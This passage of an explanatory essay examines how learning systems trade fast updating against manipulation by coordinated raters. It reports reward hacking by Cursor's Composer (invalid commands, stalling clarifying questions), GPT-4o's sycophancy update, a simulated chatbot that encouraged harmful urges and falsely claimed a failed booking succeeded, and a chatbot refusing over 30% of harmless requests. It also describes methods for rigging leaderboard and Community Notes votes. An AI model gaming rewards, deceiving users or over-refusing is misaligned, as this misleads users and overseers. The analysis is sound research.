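Lykouris and colleagues prove that any learner with logarithmic regret on honest data must, in the worst case, lose an amount proportional to C. If a group supplies a constant share of the feedback, the loss per round never disappears, as with the manipulation budget discussed earlier. In the hardest honest case, the algorithm of Gupta and colleagues tolerates corruption of order √(T/K) with almost no additional loss. With a million rounds and ten options, that is about 316 fully altered rewards, or 0.03% of the total.

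Without corruption, both algorithms perform within a logarithmic factor of the standard ones, so robustness seems to do little harm to honest users. But the theory assumes that the true average rewards never change, and therefore that honest users' preferences stay fixed.

#### Changing rewards

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, drop that assumption and keep the feedback honest. They limit the total change, V, which adds up the largest change in any option's average reward from each round to the next. They compare the learner with someone who always knows which option is currently best. The lowest regret that any rule can guarantee is then of order

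(K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

whereas with fixed rewards it is of order √T.

The proof divides the rounds into blocks and, in each block, makes one randomly chosen option slightly better than the rest. An average over 10,000 rounds has a chance error of about 0.01, so the learner can't reliably find an advantage of 0.01 within a block of that length. By the time it has enough data, a different option may be the best. A million rounds contain 100 such blocks, so the total change is V = 100 × 0.01 = 1. The learner misses out on about 0.01 of reward per round, or 10,000 in total, compared with about 1,000 if nothing had changed. These figures leave out constants and the effect of K, but they suggest that even modest changes in users' preferences can make the learner miss out on much more reward.

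Besbes and colleagues describe a tension between remembering and forgetting, which is the same as the trade-off between noise and tracking lag. How the learner forgets seems to matter little. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, prove that restarting at intervals, using only recent observations, and gradually reducing the weight of old ones can all achieve the best possible growth rate. But the length of the memory matters, and the right length depends on how much users' wishes will change, which a company has to guess.

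#### Corruption and change together

In the models of corrupted rewards, a sincere change of mind counts as corruption. If users turn against an option and its average reward falls by 0.3 for the next 10,000 rounds, C rises by 3,000. The algorithm by Gupta and colleagues would also be slow to notice a late change, because its later periods are very long.

Lykouris and colleagues measure regret with the altered rewards, while Gupta and colleagues use the original averages. The altered rewards are the right standard when the feedback is sincere, because they record what people now want, and the original averages are right when people were paid to give it. The choice of standard can also affect how much regret the alterations add. *Accelerated Rates between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization* (2023) measures regret against the altered data, in a setting without the bandit's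 limited feedback, and finds additional regret of order √C. For C = 100, that would be about 10, compared with 100 for a term of order C.

Other work treats drift and corruption as mathematically interchangeable. *Constrained Online Two-stage Stochastic Optimization* (2023) lists a changing environment as one source of corruption, with a performance loss proportional to the number of corruptions. *Non-Stationary Latent Auto-Regressive Bandits* (2024) converts a drifting problem into a fixed one with corrupted inputs. For a more complex type of learner whose environment may be both changing and corrupted, *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) cites a guarantee of order √T + C, where C grows by the same amount for a given change whether or not anyone is lying.

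A learner can separate the two if it knows how the feedback is distorted. *Local Differential Privacy for Sequential Decision Making in a Changing Environment* (2023) studies rewards that change abruptly and are distorted in a known way. For example, people might protect their privacy by reversing their answer with 10% probability. If 26% of the reported answers are favourable, the true share must be 20%, and the learner can apply the same correction after every change. It can't correct for a coordinated group in this way because it doesn't know how often the group lies.

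Limiting each person's influence can also hinder learning. *Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (2025) considers learners with differential privacy, which guarantees that no single input can change the probabilities of the learner's choices by much. A parameter ε sets the limit, with smaller values allowing less influence. If the best option changes S times in T rounds and ε is below roughly √(S/T), an opponent who reacts to the learner's choices can cause any such learner regret proportional to T. With 100 changes in 10,000 rounds, the threshold is about 0.1, which allows one input to change a probability by about a tenth. Regret can still grow more slowly than T if the rewards are fixed in advance. Ordinary users are probably closer to that case, since they don't change their wishes to defeat the company.

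### What does old data cost in practice?

Jackson and colleagues make the most explicit commercial case for updating quickly. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) from users' interactions with the current model. It turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and tests the result for regressions before releasing it. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

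The main reason to update quickly is that the training data then come from the model being trained, or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues say the reward is still noisy, and they need large batches to make progress. They expect older data to make training harder and increase the risk of overoptimisation.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. These are Cursor's own figures, published without sample sizes or margins of error. They suggest that learning from users helped, but Cursor did not report a comparison with slower updates, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on the five-hour cycle.

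At Meta, Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same chatbot, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy with fresh prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth (how much active users use the product) and 1.6% more engagement breadth (how regularly people use it). This is fairly direct evidence that using old data has a downside, although people may use a chatbot more without being better off.

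Their reward models also lost accuracy quickly as they aged. Annotators chatted with the characters and picked the better of two answers at each turn. Nie and colleagues then tested how often reward models of different ages predicted the choice. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Reward model's latest training data (2024) | September choices | October choices | November choices | December choices |
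|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| 18 October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| 18 November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| 29 December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The September reward model did no better than guessing on the October batch, less than a month later. It still got 57% right on a simpler task, in which annotators judged the end of a finished conversation. The conversations may have been different, even if the annotators' tastes hadn't changed.

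The December reward model was trained on all the batches, and it predicted the old choices as well as the new ones. Keeping old data therefore did little harm here, while lacking new data did a lot. If this holds for users' ratings too, a company that wants its model to update slowly would lose less by averaging over a long history than by waiting months to collect anything new. But the annotators worked under consistent guidelines, so old and new choices rarely conflicted. When users reverse their opinion, old ratings pull the model the wrong way.

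A slow release cycle also prolongs the company's own mistakes. Two successive versions of Meta's chatbot refused more than 30% of harmless requests in internal tests, and later versions corrected this. Nie and colleagues say such problems usually disappear within a few versions. They produced 15 versions in about 15 months, so a few versions took a few months, whereas three versions at Cursor's fastest pace take 15 hours.

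#### Mistakes that fast training made

Fast updating also brought problems at Cursor, where the model, Composer, twice learned to exploit a flaw in its reward. Composer often has to use tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor initially discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it received no penalty for them. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid commands as bad examples.

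In the other case, the model started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of answers containing edits would have fallen steeply if the company had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real users makes such exploits more likely but also easier to catch, because users who are trying to get work done will complain. That is plausible for broken commands but less convincing for the clarifying questions, where the company caught the problem through monitoring and users' reactions had evidently not been enough to stop it. Complaints would also be a weak safeguard against a coordinated group, because its members would praise the behaviour they had planted.

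Cursor's cycle may slow down for reasons unrelated to safety. Users currently react within an hour of a suggested edit. As the model takes on longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect users to react less often, but more informatively, because they will be judging finished work.

### When sincere ratings mislead

The drawback of slow updating discussed so far is that users wait longer for what they want. But ratings reflect their preferences imperfectly, and a model that updates quickly also learns the errors in those ratings sooner. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

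OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believes that this reward, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each of those other changes had looked beneficial by itself. This was an early assessment, so exactly how much the ratings contributed is unknown. Nothing suggests that anyone rated dishonestly.

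The usual checks did not stop the release. Most tests before launch looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response.

The problem then became apparent within days:

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
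|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began to release the update |
| Friday 25 | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model |
| Monday 28 | Began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Some forms of slower updating would probably have helped. A lower weight on the new ratings would have preserved more of the main reward's influence, and a more gradual release would have exposed fewer people to the update. But a gradual release might also have delayed the discovery, since the A/B tests on a small group had not revealed the problem. A long interval between releases wasn't enough, because GPT-4o already received major updates only about every ten weeks.

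Restoring an old version was also much faster than learning from new feedback would have been. In the model with one number, even a chatbot with η = 0.5 needs four rounds to remove 90% of an error. At the pace of GPT-4o's major updates, that is nearly ten months. A company that can restore an old version quickly has less reason to make every update slow, but it has to notice the fault and know which version to restore. If the same change had built up over ten releases, no single release would have stood out as the mistake.

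#### How training strengthens a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how honest raters can make a model more sycophantic. If raters slightly favour answers that agree with them, the reward model may learn to favour agreement. Training then makes agreement more common than in the original model, even when the user is wrong.

Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false belief with probability p, and agreeing answers earn on average Δr more reward than corrections. When the training pressure is weak, the probability of agreement rises by approximately

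p × (1 − p) × Δr/β

where β is the strength of the anchor. With Δr/β = 0.5, a model that agreed 20% of the time moves to about 28%, whereas the answer that started at 1% in the earlier anchor example gained only 0.6 points. A model is therefore most vulnerable on questions where its answers already vary. A stronger anchor makes the shift smaller but leaves its direction the same. Shapira and colleagues found such reward gaps on many prompts, and training on the reward changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

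One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. The developer has to know which fault to look for, but unlike slow updating, this method corrects one bias and lets the model learn everything else at full speed.

Meta's experience suggests that agreement is only one of several such faults. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict users' reactions but decided against using them as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. People often ignored a helpful clarifying question and gave a thumbs up to the concrete answer that followed, so the thumbs-up model scored long answers higher than questions. People also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the model learned to score flattery highly. The reaction models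 could also improve their predictions by recognising the type of conversation, because some types attract more favourable reactions than others. And they gave too much weight to the mood of earlier messages.

Letting such models only help select training data, as Meta does, limits the harm that ratings can do, whether or not they are sincere. It also limits how much users can change the chatbot through their ratings.

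#### A susceptible minority

An older experiment examined what happens when only a few users give harmful feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with KTO on simulated users' thumbs up and down. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about urges such as drug use or violence. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to act on the urges.

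Even when susceptible users made up only 2% of all users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encourage them, while behaving properly towards everyone else. Their small share gave little protection because nearly all the relevant feedback in their conversations favoured the same behaviour, as happens when only a coordinated group rates the answers to a question.

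In one setting, a chatbot handled travel bookings, the booking tool failed, and every user gave exploitable feedback. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. Across the settings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. A few rounds can take a day at one company and most of a year at another, so a longer interval between releases would at least have delayed the harm.

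Diluting the feedback, another form of inertia, worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed existing safety data into every round, but the therapy chatbot remained harmful even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another language model judged harmful was often more effective. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and began to talk users out of travelling.

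The users were simulated, and the researchers describe some of the situations as unrealistic, so the experiment can't show how often real ratings would have this effect. It does raise doubts about whether a company would use the extra time slow updating gives it, because with 2% of users susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety data made harmful models score better on such tests without making them much safer.

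## What happened to systems that learn from public ratings?

Several public systems already depend on ratings from large crowds, and some of them change slowly by design. A long record of honest ratings makes such a system harder to manipulate, but it gives new items little protection. Locking a result prevents both later attacks and later corrections. Most of the figures come from simulated attacks on real data.

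### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within hours it was posting racist remarks, and Microsoft took it offline. The company apologised two days later in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

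Public accounts don't establish that users retrained the chatbot Tay. Neowin reported that users could tell Tay to repeat their words, and that some of its hateful posts were repetitions of this kind, which require no learning. There are some signs that Tay did learn. Its website said it would get smarter the more people chatted with it, and eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes it as first parroting users and later generating offensive remarks of its own. But a chatbot that follows the tone of a conversation could make the same shift with fixed weights.

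Slow updating would not have stopped the repeated messages. If Tay did learn within hours, a longer release interval would have delayed the damage and given Microsoft time to test each new version. In either case, Tay is weak evidence about slow updating because its users sent messages rather than ratings.

### What a long record does for a leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The votes determine a public ranking, which can affect a developer's publicity, funding and revenue.

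Arena first used online Elo scores, which change after every vote:

new score = old score + step size × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Arena later switched to Bradley–Terry scores, which come from fitting the formula given earlier for reward models to all the votes at once. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the switch to better statistical estimation. The switch also increased inertia, because an old vote now counts as much as a new one and each additional vote matters less as the total grows.

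This works very well against noise. Min and colleagues started from about 1.7 million real votes and simulated new ones. Around 27,000 ordinary votes raised one small model, Phi-3-small, by one place, while manipulated votes raised it by 15. Ordinary votes mostly cancel out, whereas a coordinated group's votes all push in the same direction, as in the calculation with θ.

To manipulate the ranking, a group must first work out which anonymous model wrote which answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the words in the answers and identified most models with more than 95% accuracy. They then simulated an attacker who votes only when the target model seems to be present. Because Arena picks the pairs, the attacker has to view many comparisons for every vote.

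| Change in rank | Votes the model already had | Manipulated votes needed | Comparisons viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2nd to 3rd | 20,071 | 454 | 29,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), 3rd to 4th | 77,509 | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B, 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

Models with many votes were generally harder to move, but the rating gap to the next model also mattered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet climbed four places with manipulated votes equal to 7% of its existing votes, while LLaMA-13B needed 16%.

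An attacker can avoid most of the wait for the target model to appear in a comparison. Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can help the target, for instance by lowering the score of a rival just ahead of it. Min and colleagues used every comparison in this way and found that hundreds of votes could be enough to improve a model's rank.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack on a public set of about 100,000 votes covering 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 votes raised models by as many as 20 places, and 23 of them rose by more than ten. Rising two or three places typically took fewer than 2,000 votes. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move, which helps explain why the estimates vary so much.

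Fleisig and colleagues also found that the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. If 2,000 manipulated votes produce a given rise in a dataset of 100,000 votes, a similar rise in a dataset of five million would take about 100,000 manipulated votes. Accumulated votes therefore provide protection, but a group with enough accounts or time can still overcome it.

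Continuing to count old votes also does little harm on a leaderboard. Arena's scoring assumes that a model doesn't change after its developer submits it, so an old vote is still informative, unlike an old rating from a chatbot user whose wishes have changed.

#### Honest votes on chosen prompts

A group can manipulate a leaderboard without casting a dishonest vote. If a model does unusually well in one language, its supporters can write their prompts in that language and vote for whichever answer is better. In simulations by Fleisig and colleagues, adding comparisons in Hungarian raised Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th, and as few as 500 additional prompts changed some models' rankings. A filter for false votes would not detect this, because each vote was an accurate judgement and only the choice of questions was unrepresentative.

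Dishonest voters can be hard to detect. Huang and colleagues tested a detector that looks for people whose preferences differ from everyone else's. It caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target was absent, but attackers could avoid it by following the public ranking in those votes. Adding random errors to the published ranking exposed attackers who copied it, but also misled honest readers.

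Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. It already had some protection against bots and was adding logins and further checks. Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack would cost about $440 if there were no safeguards, nearly all of it for building a classifier.

### Early ratings matter most

Accumulated ratings can't protect an item that hasn't been rated yet. In *Hijacking online reviews*, Fujisaki and Yang (2026) simulate a site with 50 items and one malicious reviewer, who gives the worst item the highest rating and the best item the lowest. Later visitors are more likely to review items with a high average, so an early rating can affect which items get attention.

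The two ratings did the most damage when no honest reviews had come before them. With two honest reviews per item, the effect was much smaller, and with five or ten it was almost negligible. Malicious ratings spread over many items did less harm than the two targeted ones, because they partly evened out the differences in popularity that amplify an attack.

Fujisaki and Yang suggest that sites delay or reduce the influence of popularity until an item has a minimum number of honest reviews. Unlike a small step size, this slows the system only while evidence is scarce. But the simulation had only one attacker. A group could supply the minimum number of reviews itself, unless the site can recognise independent reviewers.

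The same weakness probably affects new models on a leaderboard. They start with few votes, and Huang and colleagues note that Arena is more likely to select a newly released model for comparison. A manipulator would then have fewer existing votes to outweigh and a shorter wait between chances to vote on the target model.

### Thresholds and locks in Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, contains several explicit forms of inertia. Contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X doesn't simply count the ratings. It looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, using the model

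predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's position × note's position)

The positions lie on a single scale, which usually corresponds to political orientation. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of its support and the score stays low. The score rises when both sides like the note, because the positions can't explain that support.

X then slows the effect of that score in several steps:

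1. A new note has the status "Needs More Ratings", and the public doesn't see it.
2. The note can become "Helpful" once its score passes a threshold, typically 0.40. X can first hold a provisionally helpful note for a stabilisation period while it gathers more ratings, so a few early raters are less likely to publish it by themselves.
3. A helpful note keeps its status until its score falls below 0.39. This gap stops a note from repeatedly appearing and disappearing when its score moves slightly around 0.40.
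4. After two weeks, X locks the status. Further ratings no longer change whether people see the note.

The gap between 0.40 and 0.39 protects against small random changes, but a group that can move the score by a few hundredths will cross it easily. The lock is much stronger because, in terms of the calculation with θ, it sets the step size to zero. A patient group therefore can't wait until interest has faded and then take down an old note.

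The lock protects manipulated results just as well. Suppose a group pushes a poor note over the threshold on the twelfth day and keeps it there until the lock. Contributors who discover the mistake a week later can no longer correct it with their ratings. Honest ratings could gradually reverse a burst attack if there were no lock, but the group knows the deadline in advance and only has to keep the note above the threshold until then.

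#### A campaign on Telegram

Columbia Journalism Review describes an attempt to influence a note. An account called Shadow of Ezra made an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, and a note refuting the claim became "Helpful" about three hours after a contributor proposed it. Shadow of Ezra then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate the note as not helpful. About 24 hours later, the note lost its status. Researchers found at least 20 other cases in which this channel or another one had urged subscribers to rate notes.

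The order of events doesn't prove that the campaign caused the note to lose its helpful status. About 30% of the notes that X displays later lose that status, many of them presumably without any campaign. But if the subscribers were responsible, X's forms of inertia did not stop them. A longer stabilisation period would have delayed a useful note, and the two-week lock came far too late. A lock after three hours would have saved this note, but it would also have made permanent any poor note that a group managed to get rated helpful in its first three hours.

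#### How few ratings a group needs

Requiring agreement across political lines makes a simple voting campaign less effective, because raters who share one position add little to a note's score. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) show how a group could fake such agreement. The group's accounts first rate existing notes so that the system places some accounts on the left and others on the right. All the accounts then rate the target note as helpful.

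Selvam and colleagues tested the first step by simulating 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes. Each account predicted a note's score and position from its text, then gave the rating that someone at the account's intended position would have given. The accounts ended up spread from −0.4 to 0.4 on the scale, while real raters range from about −1 to 1.

For the second step, the researchers calculated how many added ratings would push real notes over the threshold. They included only notes less than two weeks old, because X had locked the rest.

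| Note's score before the attack | Fewer than ten ratings suffice, positions from −0.4 to 0.4 | Fewer than ten ratings suffice, positions from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% of notes | 1.0% of notes |
| Below 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all that miss the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

Very poor notes were hard to promote, but notes already close to the threshold often needed only a small push. A group can exploit a threshold efficiently by choosing items on which a few ratings will make a visible difference.

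A rating of "not helpful" can raise a note's score. The system in effect fits a line to the ratings, with the raters' positions along the horizontal axis, and the score is the line's height at position zero. Suppose everyone so far is at about −0.5 and likes the note. A rater at −1 who dislikes it makes the line steeper, which raises its height at zero. A company that looked only for unusual numbers of favourable ratings would miss this.

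Selvam and colleagues estimate that ten accounts and ten ratings would cost about $30.50, mostly for phone numbers to verify the accounts. The estimate covers one note and leaves out X's other safeguards. X looks for accounts that often rate the same notes, and it checks whether a note still does well without the most active 0.1% of raters. According to the Community Notes documentation, ratings from people with a good record count for more. A displayed note also attracts new ratings, so a poor one may soon lose its status. Repeated attacks are therefore harder than the estimate suggests. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so they know the system in detail but also have an interest in how secure it appears.

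X's remedy, which doesn't rely on waiting, is to ask a sample of contributors for ratings and calculate a second score from their answers alone. If the two scores differ too much, X blocks the note from being marked helpful. A group that directs its accounts to rate a particular note can't control whom X asks. If X asked 1% of contributors, the group would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the estimated cost to roughly $3,000. Selvam and colleagues prefer this to a higher threshold or a larger minimum number of ratings, because those would also delay good notes.

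### A safety filter that reacts to a few users

Some proposed recommender systems use clicks on a "Not Interested" button to limit how much unwanted content people see. Each system estimates how likely a user is to reject each video and removes videos for which that probability is above a threshold. It uses past clicks to choose the threshold so that, on average, no more than a set fraction of the recommended videos are unwanted.

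*With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni et al., 2026) studies what happens when a group of users rejects videos strategically. The system treats the extra rejections as a sign of higher risk and filters more strictly for everyone. If a fraction k of users reject everything they see, the limit on unwanted videos for the rest falls from about A to A − k. If A is 2% and k is 1%, the group uses up half of the permitted risk. The guarantee still holds and honest users see less unwanted content, but they also lose many videos they would have liked.

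In tests on data from Kuaishou, a large video platform, a group of about 40 users, or 1% of the total, reduced the quality of other people's recommendations by up to 20%. Quality was measured by nDCG, which is higher when relevant videos appear near the top of a list. In the worst cases, up to 80% of recommended videos were ones the user had already seen, because the system replaces filtered videos with old ones that it treats as safe.

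These figures assume that the group knows the system's internal risk estimates and rejects videos that it rates as safe. The system then has to make its filter very strict to remove those videos. The attack was weaker without this knowledge. When 0.2% of users rejected a tenth of the videos they saw, the quality measure fell by about 10% if they knew the estimates and by about 2% if they instead chose videos with many likes.

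A small group can have this much effect because honest users rarely press the button, just as few users give hearts at Meta. Averaging clicks over a longer period or recalibrating less often would only delay the stricter filter if the group kept clicking.

The group could lower the general quality of recommendations but couldn't target one kind of content. When its members rejected only videos with a particular tag, people saw about as many of those videos as when the group rejected the same number of videos at random. The filter depends on how many videos users reject and on the existing risk estimates. De Toni and colleagues did not retrain the system that ranks the videos, and a system that also learned new preferences from the clicks might behave differently.

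The fix was to set the filter separately for each user, so that a person's clicks affected only their own recommendations. Under the strongest attack, this raised the quality measure by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and removed almost all of the repeated videos, without slowing anyone's feedback. These were simulations on past data, though, and people using a live system might react to the changes. A company also can't apply this fix to the weights that all of a chatbot's users share, because training those weights on one person's ratings can change the answers other people get.

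### Scoring items and training a language model

These systems assign scores to things that already exist, such as notes, videos and models. A language model applies what it learns from a rating to other prompts, as in the coin-toss attack. A vote on Arena can also affect models that were not in the comparison, but through a known formula. Arena can remove suspicious votes and recalculate the ranking, whereas a company that finds misleading ratings in its training data may have to restore an older model or train a new one.

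This difference also affects how well old data protects a system. On a leaderboard, the number of votes an attacker needs grows with the dataset, because past votes concern the same models whose ranks the attacker wants to change. Most past ratings of a chatbot concern questions other than the one the attacker is targeting, and unrelated ratings did little to weaken the coin-toss attack. So on an obscure subject, a chatbot with a million stored ratings may be as easy to manipulate as an item with no reviews.

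Locks are also harder to apply to language models. X can freeze one note and leave the others open to new ratings. A language model has no separate entry for each answer, so freezing its weights stops all learning. A company could keep fixed reference answers to important questions and train every new version to match them, but it would have to choose the questions in advance and update the answers when the facts changed.

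Language models may be harder to attack in one respect. X publishes its scoring code immediately and its ratings after 48 hours, and Arena publishes its ranking. An attacker can use these to estimate how many ratings they need and which items are close to a threshold. Someone rating a chatbot usually can't tell whether the company uses their rating or how much weight it gets. They can only ask the next version the same question and see whether the answer has changed.

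## What has to be added to slowness?

A small step size treats all feedback alike, so it delays a coalition and honest users by the same number of rounds. To tell them apart, a company needs information that it loses when it pools everyone's ratings, such as who sent each rating, what that person sent before, or how the rated answer turned out. Some methods that use this information reduce a coalition's final effect as well as delaying it. The evidence for most of these methods comes from proofs or small simulations, and nearly all of them disadvantage honest users in some way.

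### A memory for each contributor

In federated learning, many devices train one shared model on their own data. Each device sends a server an update, which is a proposed change to the model's weights, and the server combines the updates. Engineers had tried to protect this step with medians and similar rules that ignore extreme updates. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, explain why such rules fail against a patient attacker. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for participants who may send anything at all.)

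Honest updates vary by chance, because each device computes them from a small random sample of its data. An attacker can hide a small bias in this variation, so that no single round looks suspicious. Because the bias always points the same way, its effect accumulates over rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this attack can defeat any rule that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds. If attackers make up a share α of the participants and honest updates have variance σ², an error proportional to ασ² can remain however long training continues.

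Their remedy is for each contributor i to send a running average of its updates:

m_i(t) = (1 − γ) × new update + γ × m_i(t−1)

With γ = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten rounds. Chance errors largely cancel out, as in the calculation with θ, so the averages of honest contributors lie close together and a constant bias begins to stand out. The server then limits how far each contributor can pull the result away from the previous one. If v is the previous result and τ is a chosen radius, the new result is

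v + the average over all contributors of (m_i − v) × min(1, τ/|m_i − v|)

In centred clipping, the server counts a contributor within the radius τ in full and treats anyone further away as if they were exactly τ away in the same direction.

An example with a model that is a single number shows what the memory adds. The model starts where honest contributors want it, and their updates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The server sets the clipping radius at three standard deviations of their running averages, so it rarely clips an honest contributor. A coalition with a share α of 10% then pushes as hard as the radius allows. The model stops where the honest contributors' pull balances that push, which is α/(1 − α) radii from its starting point, or one ninth of a radius here. Kloft and Laskov found the same limit for their anomaly detector.

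| Memory (γ) | Standard deviation of honest running averages | Radius | Largest lasting shift | Rounds until the averages reflect 90% of an honest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.076 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 0.071 | 0.21 | 0.024 | 230 |

Unlike a smaller step size, a longer memory lowers the ceiling. A small step size averages feedback over time after the company has pooled it, when nobody can separate the coalition's part from the rest. A longer memory averages each person's updates before they are pooled, which lets the server use a much tighter radius. But honest changes take longer to appear, as the last column shows.

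A smaller push can still get through. Suppose the coalition sends 0.5 in every round. Without memory, that is half a standard deviation from the honest average. With γ = 0.9 it is 2.2 standard deviations away, and with γ = 0.99 it is 7.1, which is the only one of the three distances that exceeds the radius.

The formal guarantee is weaker than the example may suggest. It covers centred clipping only if attackers make up at most 10% of contributors. At 10%, it allows a squared error up to 400 times the typical squared distance between two honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to find the best constants, so the real error may be much smaller. They also prove that training with running averages converges despite the attackers, at a rate that depends on 1/n + α, where n is the number of contributors and α is the attackers' share. With 1,000 contributors, a 10% coalition raises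 1/n + α from 0.001 to 0.101, so reaching the same bound takes about 100 times as many rounds.

In the experiments, 25 contributors trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Five were hostile, except in one type of attack, where 11 were. Running averages generally improved every combining rule, and centred clipping did best in almost all the tests. Against attacks disguised as honest variation, it performed nearly as well as training without attackers.

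#### Attackers can remember too

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) argues that these results gave a false sense of security, because the attacks did not account for the running averages. The server has to send everyone the new model, so anyone who knows the learning rate can work out the last combined update. The server will clip around that update, and the attack places false updates where clipping does little to them. It reduced the accuracy of image classifiers by up to 33% in the cases that suited the attacker best.

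Özfatura and colleagues then propose another defence and report that it works against their own attack and the earlier ones. Centred clipping also looked strong until someone designed an attack for it, so their result deserves some caution.

These attackers can predict what honest contributors will send, and they can submit any numbers they like. People who rate a chatbot's answers with buttons can do neither, so the attack would be much harder for them. But the defence would also be harder to use. At Meta, users put a heart on about one message in a thousand, and a running average of so few ratings would contain little information. The theory also assumes that honest contributors differ only by chance, but chatbot users have lasting differences in taste that averaging doesn't remove. A sincere minority would gradually stand out just as a coalition does, and the server would clip both.

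The method also needs stable identities. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the lasting error returns under any rule if attackers can use different accounts in every round. They suggest registering participants in advance. By the earlier estimate for Community Notes, a verified account costs about $3, so a determined group could afford to replace its accounts or exceed the 10% limit. Clipping alone limits a burst attack, but the defence against a patient attack depends on the running averages, which cheap accounts undermine.

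### Removing the reward for lying

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever other people report. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that some existing methods of preference tuning lack this property. Their proof uses a small example with two raters. In the invented labels used here, one cares only about brevity and the other only about detail.

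| | Brevity | Detail | True total benefit | Total if the first rater lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Answer B | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

With honest ratings, the company chooses A and the first rater gets a benefit of 1/2. The first rater can raise this to 3/4 by pretending to dislike detail as much as they like brevity, because A's apparent total then falls to 1/2 and the company chooses B. In the worst case, a single rater who misreports like this can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad.

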